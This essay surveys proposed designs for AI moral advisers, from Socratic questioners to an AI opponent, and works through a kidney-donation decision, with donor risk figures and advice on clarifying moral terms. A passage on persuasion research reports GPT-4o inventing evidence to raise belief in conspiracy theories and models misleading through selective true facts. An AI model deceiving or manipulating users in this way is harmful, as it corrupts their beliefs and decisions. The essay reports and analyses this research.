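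The strongest point in the design's favour is that advice users dislike could lead them to rethink their moral views. Suppose someone asks for utilitarian advice and the machine tells them to give half their income to charity, which they had considered supererogatory (good to do but not required). They might accept a duty to give a third, or decide that they aren't a utilitarian after all. Giubilini and Savulescu describe this as progress towards reflective equilibrium, which is "narrow" when people stay within one moral outlook and "wide" when they also weigh rival outlooks.

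But a user can also accept the advice or ignore it. Lara expects people to keep the values they chose, because they are generally reluctant to change their values and would be even more reluctant if a supposedly reliable computer had based its advice on them.

Volkman and Gabriels also question whether advice should always be dispassionate and consistent. Rosa Parks broke the law in Alabama in 1955 when she refused to give up her bus seat to a white passenger, and again when she refused to pay the fine. Anger at injustice fuelled the movement that followed, and an adviser that stuck to existing norms might have discouraged it. Giubilini and Savulescu could reply that their adviser may tell users when anger is appropriate, although its advice would still depend on principles the user had already accepted.

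### A model trained on the user's writings

People may not know their own values well enough to rank them. In *Know Thyself, Improve Thyself*, Giubilini, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024) argue that our choices and experiences partly create our values, but earlier designs treat personal morality as fixed. In one of their examples, an environmentalist has to decide whether to fly to see her family, who live far away. She cares about both her family and her carbon footprint, and may discover which matters more to her only by choosing.

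The proposed system, iSAGE, is a large language model with extra training on material the user selects. This could include reflections on ethical topics, social media posts, answers to questionnaires, conversations about dilemmas and perhaps records of behaviour. The model could run on the user's device to protect privacy. It would give reasons for its advice and help users compare their past choices with the kind of person they want to be. Friends sometimes notice patterns in our behaviour that we have missed, and a model with years of records might also detect them.

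The proposal is still theoretical. *Know Thyself, Improve Thyself* leaves open which records best reveal a person's moral values, how the system should express uncertainty and how users would react to it.

In *Against Personalized AI Moral Advisors*, Leuenberger (2025) objects that a personalised adviser would leave users less room for moral growth, because it would extrapolate cautiously from what they already believe. She prefers a general adviser that exposes people to competing views. If Dana's emails and diaries showed her avoiding physical risk for ten years, a model trained on them could predict that she would refuse to donate. That prediction would not show whether she had been right to be so cautious. Asking her what kind of person she wants to be would help, but only if the model gave her answer more weight than the ten years of records.

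Queloz (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limitations of AI Moral Advisors*, accepts this line of argument but thinks general advisers have limits too. In his view, moral truths are "asystematic", meaning roughly that they don't fit together neatly enough for a machine to infer the ones it lacks from the ones it has. A general adviser can show users more of the competing considerations, but it can't calculate how users should resolve the conflicts between them.

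### Several mentors

Volkman and Gabriels would give the user several machines with different points of view. They find Lara and Deckers' neutral assistant not Socratic enough, because the real Socrates "was a philosopher, not a neutral librarian". Their system might include virtual versions of Socrates, the Stoic Epictetus, Confucius and more modern thinkers. These mentors would argue with the user and might also argue with each other. Volkman and Gabriels compare the transcript to a book that the user co-writes and edits, and the whole system to a library.

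They thought in 2023 that developers could build this piece by piece, perhaps with existing technology. Researchers had already trained GPT-3 on the works of the philosopher Daniel Dennett, and experts on Dennett often mistook its output for his own writing. Today a user can ask one chatbot to speak for each tradition in turn. But a single model would then write all the parts, so the mentors might share blind spots even when they seemed to disagree.

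Volkman and Gabriels would judge the system like a philosophy course, by how clearly, cogently, profoundly and sensitively people join in the discussion afterwards. They admit that a bewildering range of views could make moral improvement harder. They regard this as the proper job of philosophy, but a user who has to decide soon may disagree.

### An opponent

Hohnen-Ford, Chen and colleagues built CONSIDER, a prototype that argues against the user (*Can Generative AI help people navigate Radical Moral Disagreements?*, 2026). They designed it for disagreements about issues such as abortion, immigration and war, where people's views are often part of their identity and there may be no principled middle ground. Many people avoid discussing these issues for fear of damaging their relationships or reputation, and arguing with a machine carries less of that risk.

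Some researchers have used chatbots to move people towards the middle of an opinion scale. Hohnen-Ford and colleagues don't think this is a good goal. Someone who moves from 7 to 4 on immigration may have reconsidered, but they may also be tired of the conversation or deferring to the machine.

CONSIDER instead follows John Stuart Mill, who gave three reasons in *On Liberty* for taking opposing views seriously. The other side may be right. If it is wrong, it may still have part of the truth that our own view lacks. And even if it is completely wrong, arguing with it helps us understand why we hold our view, which otherwise becomes "dead dogma". People can gain all these benefits without agreeing.

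The conversation has five stages, with separate AI agents (all using Meta's Llama 3 model) handling different parts:

1. The user chooses a topic and narrows it to something concrete, such as whether a particular action in a war was justified.
2. An agent asks what the user believes, why, and how strongly. It then writes a summary for the user to confirm or correct.
3. Another agent creates a profile of an opponent, with core values, commitments it won't give up and a main reason for rejecting the user's position.
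4. A third agent argues from this profile. It also asks questions and tries to find out whether the disagreement is about facts or values.
5. Other models analyse the transcript. They show the user where the two sides agreed and disagreed, how far the user acknowledged uncertainty, and how much considerations such as harm and fairness featured.

Hohnen-Ford and colleagues write the opponent's profile in advance because a model that improvised might gradually adopt the user's wording or reverse whatever the user said. A stable profile gives the user a coherent position to argue with.

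Sixteen experts tried CONSIDER at a seminar in February 2026 and discussed several risks. Being challenged may make people hold their views more firmly, and some will try to win the argument rather than understand it. Others may come to prefer arguing with a machine to talking with people, or start to describe their beliefs in the words of its summaries. The prototype also can't look up evidence, so it may repeat generic arguments or leave false claims unchallenged. Hohnen-Ford and colleagues have not yet tested whether CONSIDER helps users clarify their values.

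An opponent seems better suited to public controversies than to Dana's question. CONSIDER would argue that she does have a duty to donate, and she might learn something from it. But a sustained argument for giving up part of her body could pressure her, particularly if nobody then argued the other side.

### A questioner

The Socratic assistant requires more of the user than most of these designs do. Lara accepts that it will appeal only to people who at least partly share Socrates' belief that an unexamined life is not worth living. He expects them to find the conclusions they reach with it more motivating, because people care more about arguments they have worked out for themselves.

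He also considers the objection that an assistant with no substantive values cannot tell progress from skill in arguing, and so might train sophists who can defend anything. He replies that many moral positions would fail even tests of consistency, conceptual clarity and factual accuracy. Several incompatible positions would still pass, which he welcomes because it leaves users a real choice. But a cruel person's position might also pass if their principles were consistent and their information accurate, and a strictly neutral questioner could not tell them that they were wrong.

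Volkman and Gabriels object that good moral judgement takes more than the procedures of a "clever adolescent", a phrase from the philosopher Rosalind Hursthouse. Giubilini and colleagues suspect that the emphasis on logic favours the view that moral judgements are beliefs that can be true or false, and leaves too little room for emotion.

Lara wants the assistant to have no human or animal form and to avoid imitating users' feelings, since people might otherwise become attached to it or easier to manipulate. He would also let users pause the conversation to ask where its information came from. Chatbots already offer something similar when they cite sources, but their warm, chatty style conflicts with the emotional distance he wants.

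How the assistant phrases its questions also matters. Lara and Deckers let the assistant ask "Why?" repeatedly. *Artificial Philosophical Counselor* (Borisov, 2026), a guide to training AI systems for Socratic dialogue, recommends using the word sparingly because it can sound like an accusation and draw people into abstract theorising. Dana would probably give a fuller answer to "What makes this risk too serious?" than to a third "Why?"

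### Inspire or command

Landes, Voinea and Uszkai (2024), in *Rage against the authority machines*, ask whether each design works by authority or inspiration. An authority machine gives people advice to follow exactly, while an inspiration machine gives them something to think about. In their example, Sonja and Rahij are thinking of going for a walk, and Rahij can either tell Sonja that it is raining or point to the window. Either way she learns that it is raining, but in the first case she relies on his word and in the second she sees for herself.

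Landes and colleagues favour inspiration, partly for reasons that also make moral deference seem troubling, such as the loss of understanding and of practice in being virtuous. They also draw on the philosopher Iskra Fileva's argument that people owe it to their community to use their own moral judgement. People who always defer benefit from other people's thinking without contributing any, and they leave mistaken authorities unchallenged.

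Inspiration can also come from an unreliable source. Rahij often jokes that Sonja has messed up the statistics in her latest paper. One day the joke makes her think back over her draft, and she realises she really has made a mistake. Similarly, a chatbot could remind Dana of something important without being a moral expert or even being right.

A machine that asks questions isn't necessarily inspiring. "Are you sure you want to order steak instead of vegan pizza?" can be a disguised instruction. But users may come to see how they have been reasoning if they hear a blunt claim that steak is the right choice because it will give the most pleasure, and treat that claim as something to test. The machine also needs some credibility. Sonja might laugh off Rahij's joke but check her work if a colleague trained in statistics asked about it. Landes and colleagues therefore want users to take the machine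 seriously without obeying it, which they acknowledge is hard.

They class the values adviser and the ideal observer as authority machines. Users choose their principles once and may then feel that their moral work is done. They class the Socratic assistant and iSAGE as inspiration machines. The second label seems generous to iSAGE, which would base its advice on the user's own past, although it would also give reasons. An ideal observer that explained its recommendations and invited objections would not be very different from iSAGE.

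The experiments on moral advice suggest that there are limits to what design can achieve. People in those studies followed advice about as readily whether or not it came with good reasons. In a dissertation, Wolff gave participants advice on nine life-and-death dilemmas as explanations rather than simple commands. AI advice swayed people about as much as human advice did, but only when it appealed to moral rules; utilitarian advice had little effect. Anyone who sets up an inspiration machine should therefore check that users are thinking about its suggestions, for example by asking them to state the best objection in their own words.

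Other designs influence people without commanding or inspiring them. Jason Borenstein and Ronald Arkin have discussed companion robots that would nudge people towards John Rawls's principles of justice, using the sorts of encouragement and discouragement people use with each other. Lara objects that such nudges bypass people's reasoning, so people might change their behaviour without having endorsed the principles. But he accepts nudges that make people more reflective, such as a suggestion to wait before acting.

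### A comparison of four personas

In *The Art of Midwifery in LLMs*, Wu, Wang and Liu (2026) compared four roles by giving each to five models, including GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3. The Socratic persona asked probing questions and refused to give direct answers. The guardian angel offered empathy and reassurance, and the rational counsellor analysed costs, benefits and principles. The virtue exemplar combined all three and adjusted the mixture to the situation.

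The researchers tested each model in each role on six scenarios. In one, a pregnant woman has learned that her fetus has Down syndrome, and her husband wants her to end the pregnancy. In another, an employee has discovered fraud and is afraid to report it. Scripted messages, used in place of real users, described the problem, then expressed distress or raised a difficulty, and finally asked what the assistant would choose and why. The tests produced 120 conversations with three replies in each.

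The lead researcher and a student who didn't know the hypotheses scored the replies from 1 to 7 on respect for the user's autonomy, help with thinking, recognition of emotion, neutrality about values, constructive challenge and building a relationship. They worked from transcripts without the names of the models or personas. Both scored about 20% of the material and agreed fairly well, then the lead researcher scored the rest alone. Removing the names was probably not enough to hide which persona was which, because an assistant that answers everything with a question is easy to recognise.

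| Persona | Average score | Balance | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtue exemplar | 5.64 | 0.95 | 5.36 |
| Guardian angel | 5.92 | 0.82 | 4.86 |
| Socratic | 5.95 | 0.77 | 4.60 |
| Rational counsellor | 4.02 | 0.78 | 3.13 |

The final score multiplies the average of a persona's six scores by their balance. This in effect subtracts their standard deviation from the average, so uneven scores lower the result. The virtue exemplar came first because its scores were even. The Socratic persona had the highest average but lost more than a point for uneven scores, mainly because it did poorly on emotion. A user who wants someone to test their argument may not mind that weakness.

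Wu and colleagues also report that the guardian angel was better at emotional support in medical crises, while the Socratic persona was better at prompting reflection on questions about the meaning of life. All of these scores describe the assistants' replies, and the comparison involved no real users, so it can't show which persona would help anyone reason better.

Wu and colleagues recommend using the virtue exemplar by default and switching temporarily to the Socratic persona when users ask to explore their values. If there are signs of danger, such as talk of suicide, they say the assistant must immediately stop Socratic questioning, give crisis line details and suggest professional help, whatever the user prefers. They didn't test this safety rule, but the case for it doesn't depend on the scores, because someone in danger needs help more than they need to examine their assumptions.

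### What OpenAI and Anthropic tell their models

Most people who bring a moral question to a chatbot haven't chosen a role for it, so the company's default applies. In the 2025 versions of its Model Spec, OpenAI tells models to take an objective point of view by default, to describe the significant positions fairly when a topic has several, and not to pursue an agenda of their own. In its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, Anthropic asks for balanced information on genuinely contested questions. Claude should generally not volunteer opinions on hot-button issues, and may decline to share a view when asked. Both companies revise these documents, so the wording may have changed.

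These defaults are closer to a reticent adviser than to a Socratic questioner. A model can follow them by setting out the main positions on organ donation without asking Dana about her reasons. The defaults also fit public controversies better than private decisions. Whether abortion is wrong is clearly contested, but it is less clear how reticent a model should be when someone asks how much of a lottery prize to give away. In the experiment by Maier and colleagues, ChatGPT-5.5 suggested a sum in most conversations.

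### Which role for which problem

Most of these designs are proposals, and Wu and colleagues tested theirs without users, so the choice between them has to rest mainly on what each is good for.

| Situation | Suitable role | What the assistant should do |
|---|---|---|
| Factual muddle | Ideal observer, limited to gathering information | State the relevant facts and their sources plainly, and leave the principles to the user |
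| Clash of values | Questioner, with mentors or an opponent if the user wants them | Ask what matters and why, then offer views the user hasn't considered |
| Urgent decision | Values adviser | Ask for the one or two values that matter most, then give a short list of options with reasons |
| Distressed user | Guardian angel | Stop challenging the user, respond to the distress and, if safety is at risk, direct them to human help |

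Distress takes priority over everything else in the table. Otherwise, the assistant's role can change during a conversation, because an apparent factual confusion may turn out to be a clash of values once the facts are clear. The assistant should tell the user when it changes role, since a user who doesn't know it has started playing an opponent could easily mistake its arguments for its advice.

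## Checking the facts a moral judgement rests on

Most moral judgements depend on factual claims, and people often get those claims wrong. This is why Lara and Deckers put empirical support first among their assistant's six functions. They argue that facts can never fully verify a moral judgement but can refute one that relies on a false premise, and they want the assistant to press users to revise such judgements.

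### Five steps

Suppose someone never gives money to people who beg, because "they would only spend it on alcohol." An assistant could check this judgement in five steps:

1. Separate the factual premises from the moral ones. What people do with the money is a factual matter. The moral premise, which this person hasn't stated, is something like "I shouldn't pay for a stranger's drinking."
2. Ask which facts the conclusion depends on. The person may also believe that most people who beg have somewhere to sleep, but that needs checking only if it is one of their reasons for not giving.
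3. Look up the evidence and give the source, so that the user can read it too.
4. State how uncertain the evidence is. A survey from one city may not apply to another, and people may not tell researchers the truth about their drinking.
5. Ask what the user would conclude if the fact were otherwise. Someone who would refuse even a person certain to buy food has some other reason for refusing.

It can be worth asking the user whether a fact would change their conclusion before looking it up. If it wouldn't, the search is unnecessary. If the question comes later, a user who has already seen unwelcome evidence may be tempted to say that the fact never mattered.

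The assistant can also leave the search to the user. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, Li, Qian and colleagues (2026) instructed a chatbot to help people distinguish what they knew about a public policy from what they were assuming. Because it had no web access, they told it to have people who asked for facts search for themselves. A chatbot can't invent facts if it supplies none, but users who search for themselves may find only what they hoped to find. Dana would also have to make sense of medical statistics on her own.

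### From "is" to "ought"

In *A Treatise of Human Nature*, David Hume complained that writers on morality move from describing how things are to saying what people ought to do without explaining the step. Philosophers call this the gap between "is" and "ought". Dana cannot infer her duties from the number of kidney donors who die unless she adds a premise about which risks people must run for others. If an assistant lists reassuring figures and concludes that she should donate, it has supplied that premise without telling her.

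Some philosophers think a moral conclusion can follow from facts alone. In 1964 John Searle argued that if Jones says "I promise to pay you five dollars", it follows that he ought to pay, because making a promise is taking on an obligation. Critics reply that this works only for people who already accept that promises should be kept. An assistant can state the premise that connects the facts to the moral conclusion and ask whether the user accepts it, without having to settle the dispute.

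The first of the five steps is harder when a single premise mixes fact and value. Words such as "cruel", "brave" and "exploit" both describe and judge. "This farm treats its hens cruelly" is a claim about what the hens go through and a condemnation of the farm. An assistant can look up how much space the hens have and what researchers know about their pain, then ask whether the user would still call the treatment cruel. This rarely separates fact from value completely. The philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that people can't tell which acts count as cruel without some grasp of why cruelty is bad.

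Dana's premise that the operation is "very risky" is partly factual and partly evaluative. Researchers can count the donors who die or fall ill, but they can't measure how much risk makes an operation "very risky". The assistant therefore shouldn't just mark the premise true or false. It can give her the numbers and ask whether she would still describe the operation that way.

### The risk of dying

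Massie, Motter and colleagues (2024), in *Thirty-Year Trends in Perioperative Mortality Risk for Living Kidney Donors*, used a national registry to count deaths within 90 days of donation in the United States. Of 164,593 people who donated between 1993 and 2022, 36 died. The rate was about 3 in 10,000 in each of the first two decades, then fell to just under 1 in 10,000 between 2013 and 2022, when 5 of 58,656 donors died. Surgery had changed by then. In the 1990s surgeons usually made a cut of six to eight inches, according to NYU Langone, where most of the researchers work. Now they almost always remove the kidney through a much smaller cut, guided by a camera.

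Five deaths are too few for a precise estimate, and the true rate could plausibly be from 0.3 to 2 in 10,000. An accurate summary for Dana would be "about 1 in 10,000, and probably no more than 2 in 10,000."

Her own risk may differ from the average. Over the thirty years, 4 in 10,000 men died, compared with 1 in 10,000 women. Among donors since 2004, the rate was 7.5 in 10,000 for those with a history of high blood pressure and 1.4 for those without, although the first figure is based on just three deaths. The assistant should therefore ask about her blood pressure before relying on the average. It should also tell her that these figures describe people whom doctors had examined and accepted as donors, and that she has not yet been through that process.

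Kidney donors are much more likely to have complications than to die. *Increasing the Supply of Kidneys for Transplantation* cites an older study of 3,074 American donors, in which about 4 in 100 had a major complication, such as a collapsed lung, a blood clot in the lung or a heart attack. About 6 in 100 had a minor one.

### The risk of kidney failure

Losing a kidney could also harm Dana decades later, if the other one fails. Estimates of this risk depend heavily on whom donors are compared with. Doctors accept only healthy people as donors, so donors have less kidney failure than the general population even after giving up a kidney. To find out how much risk donation adds, researchers have to compare donors with people who were healthy enough to donate but didn't.

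*Risk of End-Stage Renal Disease Following Live Kidney Donation* (Muzaale, Massie and colleagues, 2014) compared 96,217 Americans who had donated a kidney between 1994 and 2011 with healthy participants in a national survey, matched by age, sex, race, blood pressure and other characteristics. It estimated that 90 in 10,000 donors would have kidney failure by age 80, compared with 14 in 10,000 similar people who kept both kidneys and 326 in 10,000 of the general population.

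| Outcome | Donors, per 10,000 | Similar healthy people who did not donate, per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Death within 90 days (2013–2022) | About 1 | Not measured |
| Major complication of surgery | About 420 | Does not apply |
| Kidney failure within 15 years | About 31 | About 4 |
| Kidney failure by age 80 | About 90 | About 14 |

The lifetime figures are less certain than the others. Muzaale and colleagues followed nobody for more than 15 years, so they estimated lifetime risk by combining rates from people of different ages. The healthy comparison group was also small, with 9,364 people, and only 17 of them had kidney failure.

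Because Dana would be giving a kidney to a stranger, the estimate for unrelated donors is particularly relevant. After 15 years, an estimated 15 in 10,000 donors who were not biologically related to the recipient had developed kidney failure, compared with 34 in 10,000 who were. This may be because relatives share a tendency to kidney disease, but the difference could also be due to chance.

Newer studies from other countries give a wide range of figures. Krättli, Buess and colleagues (2026), in *Long Term Outcomes in Living Kidney Donors Over 30 Years*, followed 1,863 Swiss donors for a median of 12 years, and three needed dialysis because their kidney had failed. In Japan, Torigoe, Tsuyuki and colleagues (2026), in *Risk of dialysis initiation within 20 years after living kidney donation*, estimated that about 1 donor in 100 starts dialysis within 20 years. Japanese donors are older, and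 half are at least 60. Neither study compared donors with equally healthy people who hadn't donated, so they don't show how much risk donating would add for Dana.

The Japanese study is a good model of how to state uncertainty. Torigoe and colleagues state their result in plain words, with a range from about 1 in 200 to 1 in 50. They explain that the range is so wide because they had to make assumptions about the four in ten new dialysis patients who had no record of whether they had ever donated a kidney.

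### Risks that Dana already takes

Few people have a feel for what 1 in 10,000 means, so the assistant could compare it with more familiar risks. About 40,000 people a year died on American roads in the early 2020s, or slightly more than 1 in 10,000 residents. The operation is therefore about as likely to be fatal as a year of traffic is for the average American. Giving birth in the United States is somewhat more dangerous, with about 2 maternal deaths per 10,000 births.

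These comparisons cover only the risk of death. Kidney failure is harder to compare with an everyday risk, but Muzaale and colleagues estimate that donation causes about one extra case for every 130 donors over a lifetime.

The choice of comparison can also influence Dana. The operation would look safe compared with mountaineering and reckless compared with a flu vaccination. It is fairer to ask which risks she actually takes and why. She may answer that she drives for her own benefit, whereas the operation would benefit someone else. She can't use accident statistics to decide whether that difference matters, because that is a moral question.

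If Dana had imagined that 1 donor in 100 dies, she might stop calling the operation very risky after seeing the figures. She might instead decide that a 1 in 130 chance of kidney failure still makes it very risky. Or she might realise that she would feel no duty to donate even if the operation were perfectly safe, in which case her judgement never depended on the risk.

### Correcting false beliefs through conversation

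Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, had 2,190 believers in conspiracy theories discuss their theory with GPT-4 Turbo, which gave them evidence against it. Their belief fell by about 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. Psychologists had long thought that evidence was especially unlikely to change such believers' minds. In a follow-up published by ADL, an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, short conversations also reduced belief in antisemitic conspiracy theories.

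Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, then tested which part of the conversation was responsible. In the first of two experiments, 1,290 people described a conspiracy theory they believed and rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. Each person next talked to GPT-4, which had been given one of several sets of instructions.

| Instructions or setting | Average fall in belief, in points |
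|---|---|
| Persuade with evidence, as in the 2024 study | 10.9 |
| Inform, without trying to persuade | 11.6 |
| Keep replies short | 13.8 |
| Tell participants beforehand that the AI will try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| Present the conversation as a debate | 11.9 |
| Persuade without evidence or reasoning | 3.8 |

Removing the evidence and reasoning was the only change that clearly weakened the effect. The experiment could have missed smaller differences, but it suggests that an assistant can correct a factual belief without trying to win the user over, which suits the Socratic design.

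The second experiment used GPT-5.2 and compared a conversation with a single message that addressed the participant's own reasons. Belief fell by 14.6 points after the conversation, 11.8 after the message, and 1.4 among people who had chatted about something unrelated. A clear paragraph about the risk Dana has in mind might therefore have most of the effect of a long conversation in correcting her idea of the death rate.

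Simple deference to a machine doesn't seem to explain why people change their minds. Participants who trusted AI less still changed their beliefs considerably. In a 2025 experiment by Boissin and colleagues, which Costello and colleagues cite, people who thought they were talking to a human expert changed theirs by a similar amount.

Even so, most participants did not abandon their theory. In the second experiment, 23% of those who had thought their theory more likely true than false thought it more likely false after the conversation. The experiments also measured beliefs about facts, so they don't show whether people who accept a correction then reconsider a moral judgement that relied on the mistake.

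### Invented and selected facts

The same method can make people's beliefs less accurate. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, recruited 3,996 Americans who were unsure about a conspiracy theory and instructed a model to argue either for or against it. Nearly all the theories were false. Standard GPT-4o, which was allowed to lie, raised belief by 11.9 points when it argued for the theory and lowered it by 12.9 when it argued against. One participant's confidence that the government spreads chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour rose from 49% to 99% after GPT-4o offered invented evidence.

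The participants were poor at noticing that the model was misleading them. They rated GPT-4o's arguments for conspiracy theories as stronger and more informative than its arguments against, and no more biased. But after the false claims were pointed out in a second conversation, average belief fell below its starting level, and the participant who had reached 99% dropped to 10%.

Telling GPT-4o to use only accurate information cut the share of clearly false claims in its arguments for conspiracy theories from 22.8% to 5.9%, and reduced the rise in belief those arguments caused to 4.6 points. Its arguments against the theories remained about as effective as before. In some conversations, the model started gathering accurate facts to support the theory and ended up arguing against it.

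However, even in the quarter of these conversations with the most accurate claims, belief in the conspiracy theory rose by about five points. A model can mislead with true statements by choosing suggestive ones and leaving out their context, which is called paltering. Checking each sentence separately won't catch this, because it doesn't show what was left out.

Making a model more persuasive can also make it less accurate. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 19 models argue about British political issues with 76,977 people, and checked 466,769 of the models' claims, of which 81% were accurate. The models were most persuasive when told to supply plenty of facts and evidence, but this instruction made some of them less accurate. Under it, 62% of the claims made by a March 2025 version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared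 with 78% under other instructions. In the most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions, 29.7% of claims were inaccurate, compared with an average of 16.0%.

The number of claims seems to have persuaded people more than the false claims did. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make things up, it became less accurate but no more persuasive. Models that made more claims also tended to get more of them wrong. An assistant that gives Dana three figures with sources is therefore safer than one that gives her twenty, and she has a realistic chance of checking three.

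In all these experiments, the researchers told the models to persuade people. An assistant that is only asked for the facts has less reason to cherry-pick or invent them. The danger is greater when it plays an opponent and has to make the best case for one side.

### Signs of failure

An assistant that writes "studies show that donation is safe" without naming a study gives the user nothing to check. A citation helps only if the source exists and supports the claim, and the source should also be recent. Before 2024, the best estimate of deaths among American donors was 3.1 in 10,000, based on people who donated between 1994 and 2009. An assistant relying on older documents could cite a real source and still give Dana a figure more than three times too high.

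One-sided selection is harder to spot, because every statement may be true. "Donors have less kidney failure than the general population" and "donation makes kidney failure six times as likely" both agree with Muzaale and colleagues' estimates. Dana would probably find the first reassuring and the second alarming. To avoid misleading her, the assistant should give the number of cases with and without donation and explain who is in the comparison group. She can also ask it for the strongest evidence against what it has just told her.

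False precision often comes from calculating more than the data support. Dividing 5 deaths by 58,656 donors gives 0.00852%, which looks more exact than "about 1 in 10,000", but a few more deaths would have changed the result a lot. It would be worse to multiply the average by separate figures for Dana's sex and blood pressure and present the product as her personal risk. Massie and colleagues did not attempt such an analysis, because too few donors had died.

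The assistant can also make a contested figure look settled by leaving out the dispute. A Norwegian study found that donors were about 11 times as likely to have kidney failure as people in a comparison group. *One size does not fit all*, a review of the risks to donors, explains why researchers questioned how widely this result applies. Only nine donors had kidney failure. All nine were blood relatives of their recipients, and most had immune-related disease that may run in families. The comparison group came from a single rural county, while the donors came from all over Norway. If the assistant mentions the figure to Dana, it should include these problems, especially since she would not be related to her recipient.

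## Clarifying terms and finding faults in the argument

Dana can have the right figures about kidney donation and still argue badly, by using one word in two senses or drawing a conclusion her premises don't support. Lara and Deckers give their assistant two functions to address such faults, conceptual clarity and argumentative logic. Clarifying terms comes first, because nobody can tell whether a conclusion follows from premises whose meaning is unclear.

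### Words that change meaning

An argument can look valid only because a word changes meaning halfway through, which logicians call equivocation. For example, someone might argue that doctors must never harm a patient, that taking out a healthy kidney harms the donor, and that doctors must therefore never take a kidney from a living person. In the first premise, "harm" probably means injuring someone without good enough reason. In the second, it means damaging the body, which surgeons do with every cut. Both premises are plausible when read this way, but not when "harm" has the same meaning in each.

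"Person" causes similar trouble in arguments about abortion. It can be a biological term for a living human being or a moral term for someone with a right to life. Someone who shows that a fetus is a person in the biological sense, and concludes that killing it is wrong, needs a further premise that every living human being has a right to life. The philosopher Mary Anne Warren made much the same complaint in 1973 about the word "human". People who oppose abortion can add the premise and defend it, but an assistant should point out that it is missing.

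Dana's own words need the same attention. By "duty" she might mean something the law can enforce, something others could blame her for not doing, or whatever she ought to do all things considered. Something can be a duty in one of these senses but not in another. In 1978, for example, a Pennsylvania court refused to make a man give bone marrow to his dying cousin, though the judge called the man's refusal "morally indefensible".

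A listener could even take "Nobody must run a serious risk" as a ban, like "nobody must touch the paintings". That would mean everyone who has given a kidney at serious risk to themselves did wrong, which Dana presumably doesn't believe.

There is a subtler problem with the term "serious risk". If "serious" just means "grave enough to cancel a duty", her principle is true by definition, because it only means that nobody has a duty to run a risk grave enough to cancel that duty. Her moral view would then be entirely in the other premise, because calling the operation "very risky" would already mean that she may refuse it. If "serious" means something she could measure, such as a chance of death above some level, the principle is a real claim that could be wrong.

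An assistant can clarify only the words on which the conclusion depends. For each one, it can offer two or more meanings, ask which the user intends, and then keep to that meaning through every step of the argument.

### Banning the word

If Dana's brother thought she did have a duty to donate, the two might disagree about what is right, or only about how to use the word "duty". In *Verbal Disputes*, the philosopher David Chalmers calls a dispute verbal when it arises wholly because the parties disagree about what some expression means.

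His main example comes from William James. A man walks round a tree while a squirrel moves round the trunk, so that the trunk is always between them. People argue about whether the man goes round the squirrel. He does if "going round" means being north of it, then east, south and west, but not if it means being in front of the squirrel, then beside it, then behind it. Once people separate the two meanings, they have nothing left to argue about.

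Meanings are often hard to state, so Chalmers recommends a test that doesn't require definitions, which he calls the method of elimination:

1. Ban the disputed word and its synonyms.
2. Look for a sentence without the word that the parties still disagree about, and that forms part of their original dispute.
3. If they find one, they can argue about that instead. If they find none, the dispute was probably verbal.
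4. If the new disagreement might be verbal too, ban its key words and repeat.

If people arguing over whether a defendant is a murderer stop using the word "murderer", they will usually still disagree about something, such as whether he held the knife. But those arguing over whether Pluto is a planet may find that they disagree only about what to call it.

With "duty", "obligation" and "must" banned, the assistant could ask Dana and her brother whether it would be good of her to donate, whether a patient on the waiting list could fairly blame her for refusing, and whether she ought to feel guilty if she refused. If both answer yes to the first question and no to the other two, they probably hold the same view and have been describing it in different words. If her brother thinks she would deserve blame, they really disagree. The method can also test apparent agreement. Dana and the assistant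 might both say "serious risk" when she means 1 death in 100 operations and the assistant means 1 in 10,000.

When people argue about what something is, Chalmers suggests replacing the disputed word with two terms, one for each meaning. "Duty-1" could stand for what others may blame Dana for not doing, and "duty-2" for what it would be best for her to do. She and her brother can then ask whether they disagree about either.

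If the assistant banned "duty", "ought", "good" and "blame" together, Dana and her brother might have no words left to express a real disagreement. Chalmers allows for this exception, though he thinks that in a language as rich as English it arises only for especially basic concepts. An assistant should therefore ban moral words a few at a time, and not assume that people agree just because they can't state their disagreement without those words.

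Some disputes over words also matter. Chalmers notes that whether a community counts an act as "torture" can seriously affect its attitudes, even when everyone agrees on what happened. If a prisoner described his treatment to an assistant, it would serve him badly by replying that "torture" was a matter of definition.

Cohnitz (2020) observes in *Verbal Disputes and Deep Conceptual Disagreements* that the right response to a merely verbal dispute is to declare it over, so mistaking a substantive dispute for a verbal one can end a discussion too soon. *Chalmers's Subscript Gambit, the Importance of Topics, and Lack of Control* finds the method helpful but objects that it assumes we control what our words mean. Dana can tell an assistant what she will mean by "duty" in their conversation, but when she later tells her family that she has no duty to donate, they will hear the word in its ordinary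 sense.

### Definitions that persuade

In 1938 the philosopher Charles Stevenson described "persuasive definitions," which give a familiar word a new descriptive meaning but keep its emotional force. This redirects people's approval or disapproval, whether or not the speaker intends it. In his example, one person says that a friend lacks culture because he has little education and speaks crudely. Another replies that the friend has plenty of culture in the true sense, which is imaginative sensitivity. The second speaker has moved the praise that goes with "culture" onto a quality the friend has, without reporting any new facts about him. Stevenson noticed that the words "true" and "real" are often signs of a persuasive definition.

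An assistant can influence someone's moral conclusion while appearing to help with vocabulary. If Dana asked what a duty was, it might tell her that a duty is any act that would prevent great suffering at an acceptable sacrifice, which would lead her towards concluding that she must donate. It might instead define a duty as something another person has a right to demand from her. She would then probably refuse, since few people think a stranger has a right to her kidney. Either definition would settle much of her question before she had begun to reason about it, and she would be less likely to challenge a definition than a recommendation.

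Lara and Deckers want experts in ethics to help supply the assistant's definitions, because concepts such as death, guilt and person have moral judgements built into them. But an expert's definition of "person" would therefore include the expert's own view of who counts morally, which is hard to reconcile with Lara and Deckers' wish for an assistant that favours no ethical theory.

The assistant can reduce the danger by offering definitions that people on different sides would accept and checking whether the user's conclusion depends on which one is chosen. If it does, the definition is a moral premise, and the assistant should state it as one in the argument so that the user can reject it.

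### Rebuilding the argument

People seldom state an argument in full, so an assistant has to reconstruct it before testing it. Philosophers recommend doing this charitably, by looking for the strongest version that the speaker would recognise as their own. It would be uncharitable to refute Dana by pointing out that firefighters must run serious risks for strangers, because she was surely thinking of people who had not taken such a job.

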